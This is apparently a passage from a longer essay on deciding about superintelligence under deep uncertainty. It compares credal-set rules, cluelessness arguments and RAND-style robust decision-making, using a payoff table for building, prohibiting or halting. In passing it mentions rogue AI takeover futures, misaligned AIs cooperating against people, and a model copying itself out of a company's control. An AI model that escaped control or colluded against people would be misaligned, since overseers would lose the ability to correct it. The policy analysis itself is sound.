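Another argument for using a credal set is that it can represent indecision that persists after one option improves slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between Build and Halt, and then inspectors find a cheaper way to enforce a halt, which adds one point to Halt's payoff in every state. If the person had judged the two options exactly equal, they should now prefer Halt, but many people would still be unable to choose. Halt would need about 36 extra points in every state to have a higher expected value than Build under every distribution in the set.

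Credal sets can also represent a group whose members disagree. Suppose half of a legislature puts p and h at 1/3 each, the other half puts them at 2/3 each, and everyone agrees that alignment and the ban would succeed or fail independently. Averaging the two distributions puts p and h at 1/2 each, but it puts the probability that both succeed at 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. The average contains a correlation that no legislator believes in. A credal set avoids this by including both distributions without averaging them.

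### The worst expected value

The gamma-maximin rule finds each option's lowest expected value across the set of reasonable distributions, then picks the option for which this value is highest. Maximin instead compares options by their worst outcome in any state, however unlikely.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 90 |
| Prohibit | 20.1 | 53.4 |
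| Halt | 19.35 | 76.9 |

Prohibit comes out slightly ahead under this rule. Each option does worst when p is 0.1 and h is 0.3, so someone following the rule chooses as if those were the true probabilities, and the highest values in the ranges don't affect the choice.

Small changes in the assumptions could change which option comes first. Halt would come first if the lowest reasonable p were 0.14 instead of 0.1, and Build would if it were above 0.27. Halt would also come first if the chance that researchers approve a misaligned system after a halt were below about 30% instead of one in three.

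Assuming that alignment and a ban succeed independently hardly affected the expected-value thresholds, but it matters here because the margin is so small. If the chooser doesn't know how the two are correlated, the credal set has to include every possible correlation. The lowest value then falls to 18 for Prohibit and only to 19 for Halt, so Halt wins. Prohibit does badly if alignment would work only in worlds where the ban holds, because a breach would then always end in catastrophe.

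In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects that gamma-maximin requires people to act as though the worst estimate for each option were correct. He argues that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

One argument for gamma-maximin is that it accounts for a common pattern of choice. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow marbles in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue makes both choices maximise expected value. Gamma-maximin recommends both because red has a higher minimum chance of winning than blue (1/3 versus 0), and "blue or yellow" has a higher minimum chance than "red or yellow" (2/3 versus 1/3).

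In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider this aversion to unknown odds irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should at least apply it to how the world turns out, not to the difference their own action makes. The payoff table shows why. Suppose a government currently allows building and considers how much it could lose by switching. With p at 0.9 and h at 0.3, it loses about 36 points by switching to Halt and about 53 by switching to Prohibit, so a cautious government keeps allowing it. But if it already had a ban, it could lose 4.5 points by switching to Halt and about 39 by switching to Build, so the same caution would lead it to keep the ban. Used this way, the rule always favours the current policy, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between extinction risks.

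### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution. (The names vary confusingly: some philosophers call maximality the liberal criterion, while Mogensen calls E-admissibility the liberal rule.)

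With the ranges above, both rules permit all three options. When h is 0.5, Build is best if p is 0.9, Halt is best if p is 0.4, and Prohibit is best if p is 0.1. Narrower ranges for p give more definite answers, even if h still runs from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Range for p | Gamma-maximin picks | Maximality and E-admissibility permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Prohibit | Prohibit, Halt |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Prohibit | All three |
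| 0.3 to 0.6 | Build | Build, Halt |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | Build | Build |

Gamma-maximin picks Build in the third row, even though it is a pessimistic rule, because it also uses the worst-case probability for the ban, and a ban with only a 0.3 chance of holding isn't worth much.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose careless researchers would approve a misaligned system nearly three times in four. This lowers Halt's payoff from 50 to 20 in the state where the halt holds and alignment would fail if tried immediately. Halt is then not the best option under any distribution in the set, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality still allows it, because Build does worse than Halt under some distributions and Prohibit does worse under others.

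Mogensen accepts that this is a weakness of maximality. It seems odd to permit a choice that no member of one's committee would vote for. But he thinks E-admissibility has worse problems. It can't permit the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, and its comparison of two options can depend on what else is available. In the example with careless researchers, it permits Halt when the only alternative is Build or the only alternative is Prohibit, but not when both are available. Mogensen tentatively prefers maximality, although he claims only that nobody can rule it out.

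### Weighting the worst against the best

Hurwicz's compromise between the best and worst outcomes also works with credal sets. The chooser puts a weight w on an option's lowest expected value and 1 − w on its highest, and picks the option with the largest total:

- Build scores 10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w.
- Halt scores 19.35w + 76.9(1 − w) = 76.9 − 57.55w.
- Prohibit scores 20.1w + 53.4(1 − w) = 53.4 − 33.3w.

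Build scores highest when w is below about 0.58, Halt when w is between about 0.58 and 0.97, and Prohibit when w is above about 0.97. Prohibit therefore comes first only for someone who gives the optimistic estimates almost no weight.

Unlike gamma-maximin, the Hurwicz rule depends on the top of the range. If the highest reasonable p were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the rule would choose Build only for w below about 0.12 and Halt for nearly every other weight. The rule also needs a value for w, and it isn't clear how to choose one. People who can't justify a p of 0.5 over 0.4 will probably have just as much trouble justifying a w of 0.6 over 0.5.

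### When every option is permitted

A rule that permits Build, Prohibit and Halt does not rank them as equally good. Two people could accept the same credal set and payoffs, and one could vote for a ban and the other against it without either making a mistake. Supporters of each option therefore have to stop calling the others irrational or argue for a narrower range of probabilities.

It still leaves a legislature without guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this on the grounds that one purpose of credal sets is to represent options that a person can't compare. Legislators can then consider factors other than the payoffs, such as whether the public has consented to the risk. Or they can use a second rule to choose among the permitted options, as Stewart does with precaution.

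In *Cluelessness*, Greaves doubts that maximality explains why people find hard choices about the distant future so uncomfortable. Maximality permits an arbitrary choice, but arbitrary choices are not usually distressing. A sensible person in the position of the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay would just take one.

A stricter rule would permit an option only if no alternative does better under any distribution in the set. With the wide ranges for p and h, it would forbid all three options, which is even less helpful. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permitted. The chooser wants to do what is permitted and has to pick something, but there is no definite fact about what is permitted to guide the choice. This view describes the discomfort of choosing rather well, but it doesn't settle how anyone should vote.

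### Cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that we can't tell which actions have better consequences overall, because most consequences lie far in the future. Greaves distinguishes two versions. In the simple version, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might be a dictator. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a dictator. Greaves argues that the two possibilities deserve equal credence, so they cancel out when we compare expected values.

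In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect an action's distant effects to be good, different but equally specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the population larger or smaller, and about whether a larger population would be good. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments don't mirror one another, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

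Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. If future generations matter, even a minute effect on the risk of human extinction would outweigh everything else, and nobody knows whether malaria bednets raise or lower that risk. If the credal set contains even one distribution under which Make-A-Wish does more good overall, maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer the bednets, even though saving a life seems obviously better.

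Many people would take this as a reason to reject the argument. Mogensen himself is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but says he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at preventing extinction escapes the problem, even though its effect on extinction risk is intended, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aim. The choice about superintelligence has the same structure as the bednet case. A ban could prevent a catastrophe, or it could leave a careless secret project to build superintelligence, and we can't assume that these possibilities cancel out.

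Greaves also offers a reason not to be too alarmed. Choosing a job, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such decisions with little discomfort. Unless they should be more troubled, altruists are wrong to feel so much discomfort about their own decisions.

### Consequences nobody has imagined

So far, the credal set has represented uncertainty about states that the chooser can list. In an essay series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this leaves out the larger difficulty, which he calls unawareness. People have never thought of many of an action's consequences, and have thought of others only in vague terms. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge variety of futures, some much worse than others.

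DiGiovanni starts by listing the possibilities we know about and adding a catch-all for everything else. He then divides each possibility into more specific versions and assigns a set of probability distributions over them, because no single distribution is justified. This gives each action a set of expected values, and one action is better than another only if it does better under every distribution. He thinks the catch-all makes these sets so wide that we can't compare any two strategies by their total effect on everyone who will ever live. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample, since they depend on people's interests and conversations.

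A pause in AI development is one of DiGiovanni's examples. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to him, summarises the case on each side. A pause would give safety research, law and the public time to prepare. But reckless developers might ignore it, and more responsible ones might stockpile work and release it all at once when the pause ended. DiGiovanni concludes that, from an impartial point of view, nobody has a justified reason to favour or oppose the pause.

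He also tests the argument on work to keep AI systems under control even if their aims are bad, using numbers he calls wild guesses. In one calculation, this work makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and a future run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. Almost all of the remaining point goes to other futures, which have a value of 0. If the rogue future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent one 2, the work has a value of 0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the value falls to −0.0122.

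This reversal requires thinking that benevolent humans might produce a future less than a third as good as a rogue AI's, a possibility many readers would exclude from their credal set. Another of his calculations is harder to dismiss. In it, the work has positive value if it lowers the probability of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point and negative value if it raises it by the same amount, which might happen if safety measures make developers complacent.

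Changing the rule does not settle whether to pause either. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes comparing the worst cases instead of requiring one option to be better under every distribution. But a misaligned system could be built with or without a pause, so the worst cases are equally bad, as they are for maximin in the payoff table. The essay suggests working out how far practical measures could make each worst case less bad, but leaves that work to people in the industry.

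### How wide should the range be?

Greaves and MacAskill think that reasonable imprecision does not undo the case for reducing AI risk. They show what someone would have to believe to reject it. Suppose there will be 10¹⁴ people in the future, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and a billion dollars spent carefully would remove only 0.001% of that risk. The money would then save

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴ lives,

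or 0.001 lives per $100. At GiveWell's figure of about $4,500 per life, $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.022. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They think that no reasonable credal set contains a distribution under which the work does so little good, although they are less sure of this than that nobody should hold such a distribution as their single best guess.

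Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness of some possibilities changes much either. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because they could not have imagined the benefits of modern science. We may be making similar mistakes, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that we can include a state for "everything I haven't thought of" and choose as well as we can with what we know.

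DiGiovanni answers that their calculation understates the danger of doing harm. It estimates how small the benefit could be, whereas he thinks the total effect could be negative. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire, but that is not enough for maximality, which rejects doing nothing only if the work has a positive expected value under every distribution in the set. Their argument also concerns paying for safety work, which supporters of Build, Prohibit and Halt can all favour. Showing that a ban reduces the risk under every reasonable distribution would require a further argument.

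Maximality's verdict can therefore depend on a single extreme distribution. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible distributions, so including or excluding an extreme one may be arbitrary. The payoff table has the same problem. With h between 0.3 and 0.8, maximality permits Prohibit if the lowest reasonable p is 0.22 but not if it is 0.24, so people who adopt maximality to avoid false precision about p still have to set the lower end of its range precisely.

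### Does maximality throw information away?

A 2026 entry in a forum competition for replies to DiGiovanni considers someone who thinks the probability that an AI pause lowers existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits this person to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing, because support looks best at 0.65 and opposition looks best at 0.45. The entry objects that only the two ends of the range affect the decision, so it makes no difference that most of the range lies above one half. It also compares the procedure to motivated reasoning, because one plausible scenario in which an option fails is enough to stop that option from winning.

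To see how much information is lost, suppose supporting the pause scores +1 if the pause lowers risk and −1 if it raises risk, and opposing the pause scores the reverse.

| Option | Value at 0.45 | Value at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Support the pause | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Oppose the pause | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Maximality does ignore that the possible gain from supporting the pause is larger than the possible loss. But the entry goes too far in comparing the result with that of someone who puts the probability at exactly one half, because the range still affects how much extra benefit would settle the choice. Someone at one half would be indifferent, so any extra benefit from supporting the pause, however small, would make them support it. The person with the range would have to support it only if that extra benefit were more than 0.2, the amount by which support trails opposition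 at 0.45. They would have to oppose it only if opposing it brought an extra benefit of more than 0.6, the amount by which opposition trails support at 0.65.

The Hurwicz rule uses both ends of the range more directly. It favors the pause if the weight on the worst value is below 0.75, and otherwise favors doing nothing. Gamma-maximin also favors doing nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* would weight the ends equally, turning a forecast of 10% to 40% into 25%. Another participant replied that this is a criticism of imprecise credences, not of maximality. That seems right, since anyone willing to use 25% no longer needs a rule for ranges.

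### Acting on a single best guess

Many philosophers and forecasters think a rational person should settle on a single probability, however weak the evidence, then calculate expected values and choose the best option. On this view, no further problem of cluelessness remains. Greaves explores alternatives but concedes that this view may be correct.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument for using a single probability instead of a range. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone offers you two bets in quick succession on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both. But if your credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value somewhere between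 −$10 and $15, and maximality lets you refuse each one in turn. A funder might similarly turn down a grant for alignment research and then a grant for enforcing a ban, even though the two together were certain to do good. A forum post with the same title as Elga's paper dismisses the argument from unawareness on these grounds.

Elga originally thought that no plausible rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged that one can. Someone who follows gamma-maximin and plans ahead will take both bets, because they see that after taking the first they would take the second to avoid a possible loss. However, gamma-maximin has problems when new evidence arrives between decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and defend rules that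 permit refusing both bets. According to the encyclopedia, a bad decision rule would not show that the beliefs are irrational. It seems fair to conclude that people with credal sets should plan their decisions together, which is a much weaker claim than Elga's.

Another entry in the forum competition defends best guesses without relying on bets, by arguing that unawareness affects everybody, not just people who care about the distant future. Nobody can list every way in which eating a sandwich might kill them, yet people eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, but have neither kind of knowledge about the distant effects of a pause. The entry replies that any given sandwich is also new, so the difference is only one of degree. A difference of degree can still justify treating the cases differently, because eating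 the sandwich is the better choice under any reasonable range for its danger, while reasonable ranges for p and h include distributions that favour each of the three options.

The same entry points out that mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so an intuition can be sound even if nobody can explain it. However, proofs eventually show which mathematicians have good intuitions, and nobody has a comparable record for predicting the effects of banning superintelligence. Forecasters of world events have a more comparable record, and some are reliably accurate. The entry places predictions about dice, geopolitics and the distant future on one scale of increasing difficulty. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that good forecasters remain accurate about the distant future.

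They also disagree about whether unknown effects cancel out. The entry gives the example of two hidden piles of objects, with a few weak reasons to think one or the other is heavier. It argues that it is reasonable to expect the piles to balance on average, even though they almost certainly don't balance exactly. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes too much, because having reasons on both sides doesn't mean they are equally strong. He tests the idea on an open letter in favour of pausing AI, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. If you had no idea whether a pause would help, he argues, another 6,000 signatures should not be enough to make you support it. Someone following the entry's approach would treat the extra signatures as evidence and adjust accordingly.

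DiGiovanni objects to choosing one number mainly because the choice is arbitrary, not because it is difficult. If someone using the payoff table takes the middle of each range as a best guess, p is 0.5 and h is 0.55. Build then scores 50, Halt 48.6 and Prohibit 39.8, so they would choose to build superintelligence. If they set p at 0.47 instead, they would choose a halt, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 0.47 from 0.5.

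Such an error would do little harm, because the two options are almost equally good near the point where the recommendation changes. But the evidence may not rule out values of p much further from that point. If the guess should have been 0.2, for example, Build would score 20 and Halt about 36.

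## Testing the options across many possible futures

A government that can't decide between a p of 0.5 and a p of 0.2 can try both, along with many other values of p and h, and see how Build, Prohibit and Halt do in each case. Robust decision-making, a method from the American research organisation RAND, is a procedure for doing this. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could still inform policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), the three suggested that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

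### How the method works

A typical analysis has six steps:

1. List the options.
2. Build a model that links each option to its outcomes.
3. Set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, and combine values from those ranges to generate many futures.
4. Score every option in every future.
5. Look for the conditions under which each option fails.
6. Revise the options to repair those failures, and repeat.

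Older forms of scenario planning used two or three futures written by hand. A computer can test a strategy in thousands of futures and find failures that nobody thought to look for. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this as stress-testing.

The RAND group sometimes says that the method only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and doesn't determine the best strategy. But its members also recommend choosing by robust satisficing, which picks the option that is good enough across the widest range of plausible futures. They accept that expected value is the better guide when probabilities are well defined.

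### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used an early form of the method to study whether governments should subsidise low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. In standard economics, a tax alone is the most efficient policy if markets work properly. A subsidy might still be worthwhile if early buyers help everybody else by showing how well a technology works or making it cheaper to produce.

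Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and both together, using a model in which simulated businesses choose among energy technologies. The businesses weigh cost and performance differently, tolerate different amounts of risk, and learn about new technology from others that have used it. Nobody knew the right values for many of the model's parameters, so they required the model to reproduce the existing mix of technologies, current emissions and the range of speeds at which new technologies had spread in the past. A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations of values to represent the remaining possibilities. They then varied the five parameters that mattered most to the choice, fixed the rest at their averages, and scored each policy by its regret.

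Combining the tax and the subsidy did better than the tax alone when businesses had different preferences and there were large gains from learning or from producing on a larger scale. Without those gains, the tax alone was best. The subsidy alone was never a viable policy. A policymaker needed to see only about a one-in-three chance that the benefits from early buyers were important to prefer the combination.

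A threshold like this is useful to people who disagree, because they only have to agree on which side of it they are on. But the threshold depends on the model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert linked climate damage to each year's emissions instead of to the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, and the combination looked less attractive.

### Fifteen futures for superintelligence

The payoff table can serve as a very simple model. Five values of p and three of h give 15 futures. If alignment and a ban succeed or fail independently, the options have these expected values:

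| Option | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, any h | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Prohibit, h = 0.3 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 36.9 |
| Prohibit, h = 0.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Prohibit, h = 0.8 | 48.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 53.4 |
| Halt, h = 0.3 | 19.4 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 45.5 | 54.2 |
| Halt, h = 0.5 | 29.3 | 37.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 63.3 |
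| Halt, h = 0.8 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 68.7 | 76.9 |

Robust satisficing also needs a standard for "good enough". An option meets a standard of 50 if it is at least as good as a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence and a 50% chance of extinction. The next table shows in how many of the 15 futures each option meets each of three possible standards.

| Required expected value | Build | Prohibit | Halt |
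|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 40 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Halt comes first when the standard is 25 or 40, and Build comes first when it is 50. Build's lead at 50 is fragile, because it scores exactly 50 in three of the nine futures where it passes. If the standard were 51, Build would pass in six futures and Halt would still pass in seven. Much higher standards favour Build again, since only Build has a chance of scoring 100. At 75, Build passes in three futures, Halt in one and Prohibit in none. Demanding a very good result can therefore lead people to choose the riskiest option.

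We can also map which option is best in each future.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.3 | Prohibit | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| h = 0.5 | Prohibit | Halt | Build | Build | Build |
| h = 0.8 | Prohibit | Halt | Halt | Build | Build |

Build is best in nine futures, and Halt and Prohibit are best in three each. But Halt is often a close second. For example, when p is 0.7 and h is 0.8, Halt scores 68.7 and Build scores 70.

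The next step is to see what the failures have in common. With a standard of 40, Build fails whenever p is below 0.4, whatever h is. Prohibit's failures depend mostly on h, and it always passes if h is at least two-thirds. Halt fails in five futures, all with h at 0.5 or below. In four of those five, no option reaches 40.

These failures suggest how to improve the options. Suppose governments could pay for inspections that cut the chance of a breach of the halt by a third but lowered Halt's score by two points in every future. Halt would then reach the standards of 25, 40 and 50 in 15, 12 and 9 futures, which puts it first at 25 and 40 and level with Build at 50. However, developers might also improve Build. If extra alignment work cut the chance of failed alignment by a third and lowered Build's score by the same two points, Build would reach the standards in 15, 12 and 12 futures. The choice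 would then depend on which improvement people could actually make. Inspectors could at least test their methods on existing data centres, whereas nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without building one.

### Changing the values and the standard

The RAND group also wants a robust strategy to perform reasonably well under different ways of valuing outcomes, but none of the three options does. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, a lasting ban is worth 99.7 instead of 60. Prohibit then meets the three standards in 15, 13 and 10 futures respectively and ranks first on each, even if Halt's value is raised correspondingly when it ends in a lasting ban. With Bostrom's life expectancies, Prohibit never reaches even 25.

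The standard could instead be at least a 75% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe. If we assume that a breach ends well whenever alignment would have worked, Prohibit meets this standard in ten futures, Halt in seven and Build in three. Requiring an expected value of 50 ranks the options in the opposite order across the same futures.

A legislature using this method would have to agree on what is good enough before anyone counted the futures in which each bill met that standard. Otherwise each party could pick the standard that favoured its own bill.

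### Do the counts hide probabilities?

Supporters of robustness complain that a policy chosen on one best guess may be disastrous under other guesses that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad think this complaint also applies to E-admissibility and gamma-maximin, because a single distribution can determine how each rule treats an option.

Robust satisficing avoids this because it ranks options by how many distributions they do well under. But counting distributions requires some way to weight them, and those weights look a lot like probabilities, which are supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty.

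Counting the 15 futures equally gives each a weight of 1/15. If those weights are probabilities, the chooser has a single p, the average of 0.5, and a single h of about 0.53. Under the expected-value rule, the chooser then picks Build, as would anyone who takes the middle of each range as a best guess. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection from Savage, who argued that anyone who can assign probabilities to the candidate probabilities is committed to a single figure.

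They answer that a credal set need not be a list of candidates with exactly one correct entry. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, the right state of belief is the whole range, and the share of it that favours an option is not the probability of anything.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many readers this answer will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. The answer also doesn't help when analysts count possible outcomes instead of probability distributions, as they usually do in robust decision-making, because exactly one outcome will happen. In the payoff table, Halt scores at least 40 in three of the four states, while Build and Prohibit each do so in two. Anyone who chooses Halt for that reason seems to treat the four states as equally likely.

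The weights are somewhat arbitrary, even if they aren't probabilities. Moving the middle value of p from 0.5 to 0.45 would put Halt ahead of Build at a standard of 50, by seven futures to six. It is probably best to try several weightings and report where the answer changes. Robalino and Lempert did something similar by mapping which policy was better under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of large gains from early adoption.

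### Why settle for good enough?

In 1966, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions. Build is best in nine of the 15 futures, so his rule picks it. The RAND group cites Starr as an inspiration but asks whether options are satisfactory rather than best. Mogensen and Thorstad look for a reason to replace "best" with "satisfactory".

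The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "satisficing", used it for people who search through options one by one and stop at the first that is good enough. The effort this saves could justify testing 1,611 combinations instead of every possible one. But it doesn't explain why someone who can already see all three options should accept less than the best.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good enough, and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval voting prevents two similar candidates from splitting the vote and letting a less popular rival win.

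For example, suppose Build and Halt are the only options, and Build is best in nine futures and Halt in six. Then suppose Build is split into a company project and a government project. The company project is a fraction of a point better when h is 0.3, and the government project is a fraction better otherwise, so the company project is best in four futures and the government project in five. Halt now wins with six, although no one has learned anything that counts against building. With approval voting and a standard of 50, each version of Build keeps all nine approvals and Halt still has seven.

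This argument works only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes. The RAND group usually defines "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options available. If regret of up to 20 points is acceptable, Build and Halt are each good enough in 12 futures, and Prohibit in nine. Removing Prohibit raises Build's count to 13 and breaks the tie, even though Prohibit was losing.

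Lempert and colleagues prefer to measure regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding vote-splitting matters much more. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe even when no better one was available. If the climate were about to make Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, that would be a catastrophe, but no choice would carry any regret. This seems right for extinction, and it is a good reason to use a fixed standard here rather than regret.

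Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim that approval voting is the best voting method. Its supporters say it often elects the candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote. But with a standard of 40, Halt gets the most approvals here, even though Build would beat both Halt and Prohibit by nine futures to six. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that voting methods with no standard for "good enough" might be better still.

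Robust satisficing does not yet have a record of success. Researchers have studied how people use and perceive tools based on it, but the policies these tools inform take decades to play out. The case for it therefore depends mainly on whether its reasoning is convincing. It may be safest to use robust satisficing to shorten the list of options, and then to rule out any that another option dominates.

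### Policies that help whether or not superintelligence comes

The payoff table assumes that someone could build superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. But they recommend robust policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

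Their preferred strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They group the measures into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press
- building technical and governmental expertise, including by funding research on AI risks
- specific defences, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, for example through open models and competing regulators

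Narayanan and Kapoor say the first three kinds would help whatever happens with AI. They concede that the last kind could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it isn't robust by their own definition, but they still recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many organisations have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build advanced models is already widespread, and falling costs would require ever more intrusive enforcement. With fewer suppliers, one flaw could also affect everybody. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because those weapons need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They think restrictions might delay access to dangerous capabilities by only a few months,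 and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could then undo them.

Scher and colleagues disagree about the bottleneck, and therefore about h, because their proposed agreement relies on inspectors finding large clusters of specialised chips. The objection that nonproliferation concentrates power applies less clearly to Prohibit, since a ban would stop everyone from building superintelligence instead of reserving it for a few companies. The objection would still apply to a ban that required tight licensing of weaker systems.

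Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their own defences. Restricting a few AI companies can look easier because the executive branch can do it alone. But because resilience depends on hundreds of institutions acting well, it is hardly a robust strategy if they probably won't.

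AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these defences suit the period when AI is close to human ability and people can still control it. They could buy valuable time then, but a much more capable system might evade them. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that defenders will use AI to keep up with attackers. The AI Futures Project answers that this would fail if all the AIs on both sides were misaligned, because they could cooperate against people, but accepts that it might work if some were aligned.

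The reply also questions whether spreading a technology widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. A government that wanted to tighten financial sanctions quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Still, the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies" and supports many of the same measures, including transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation.

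Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent position is closer to that of their critics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan regular tests for early warning of this. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. This is some evidence about how well AI does open-ended research, but AI could speed up a laboratory considerably even if it cannot write a good paper alone. The three researchers now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and say that resilience, the most neglected part, must become central.

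There is a strong case for the measures that both sides support, and governments can adopt them before they decide whether to allow anyone to build superintelligence. But a measure that helps equally under Build, Prohibit and Halt doesn't help with that decision, because it doesn't change how the three options rank. Whistleblower protection, for example, might add five points to each.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

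People who disagree about p might still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appeared. Some developers already have rules tied to warning signs. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. They also commit the companies to stopping or withholding a model if those safeguards are missing.

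Mengesha criticizes each company's triggers for covering only its own models and treating each hazard separately. The policies have no clear response to, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Other companies, cloud providers and governments would have to work out their responses during the crisis, without knowing what the others intended to do.

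Mengesha proposes a public registry to fix this. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test the plans in drills. Companies might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

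Such plans are scarce partly because everybody benefits from them while only a few pay for them. Companies also like to keep their options open, and a badly chosen threshold can raise false alarms or miss real harm. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha notes that in experiments where players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster, contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is needed, even among players who would prefer to cooperate.

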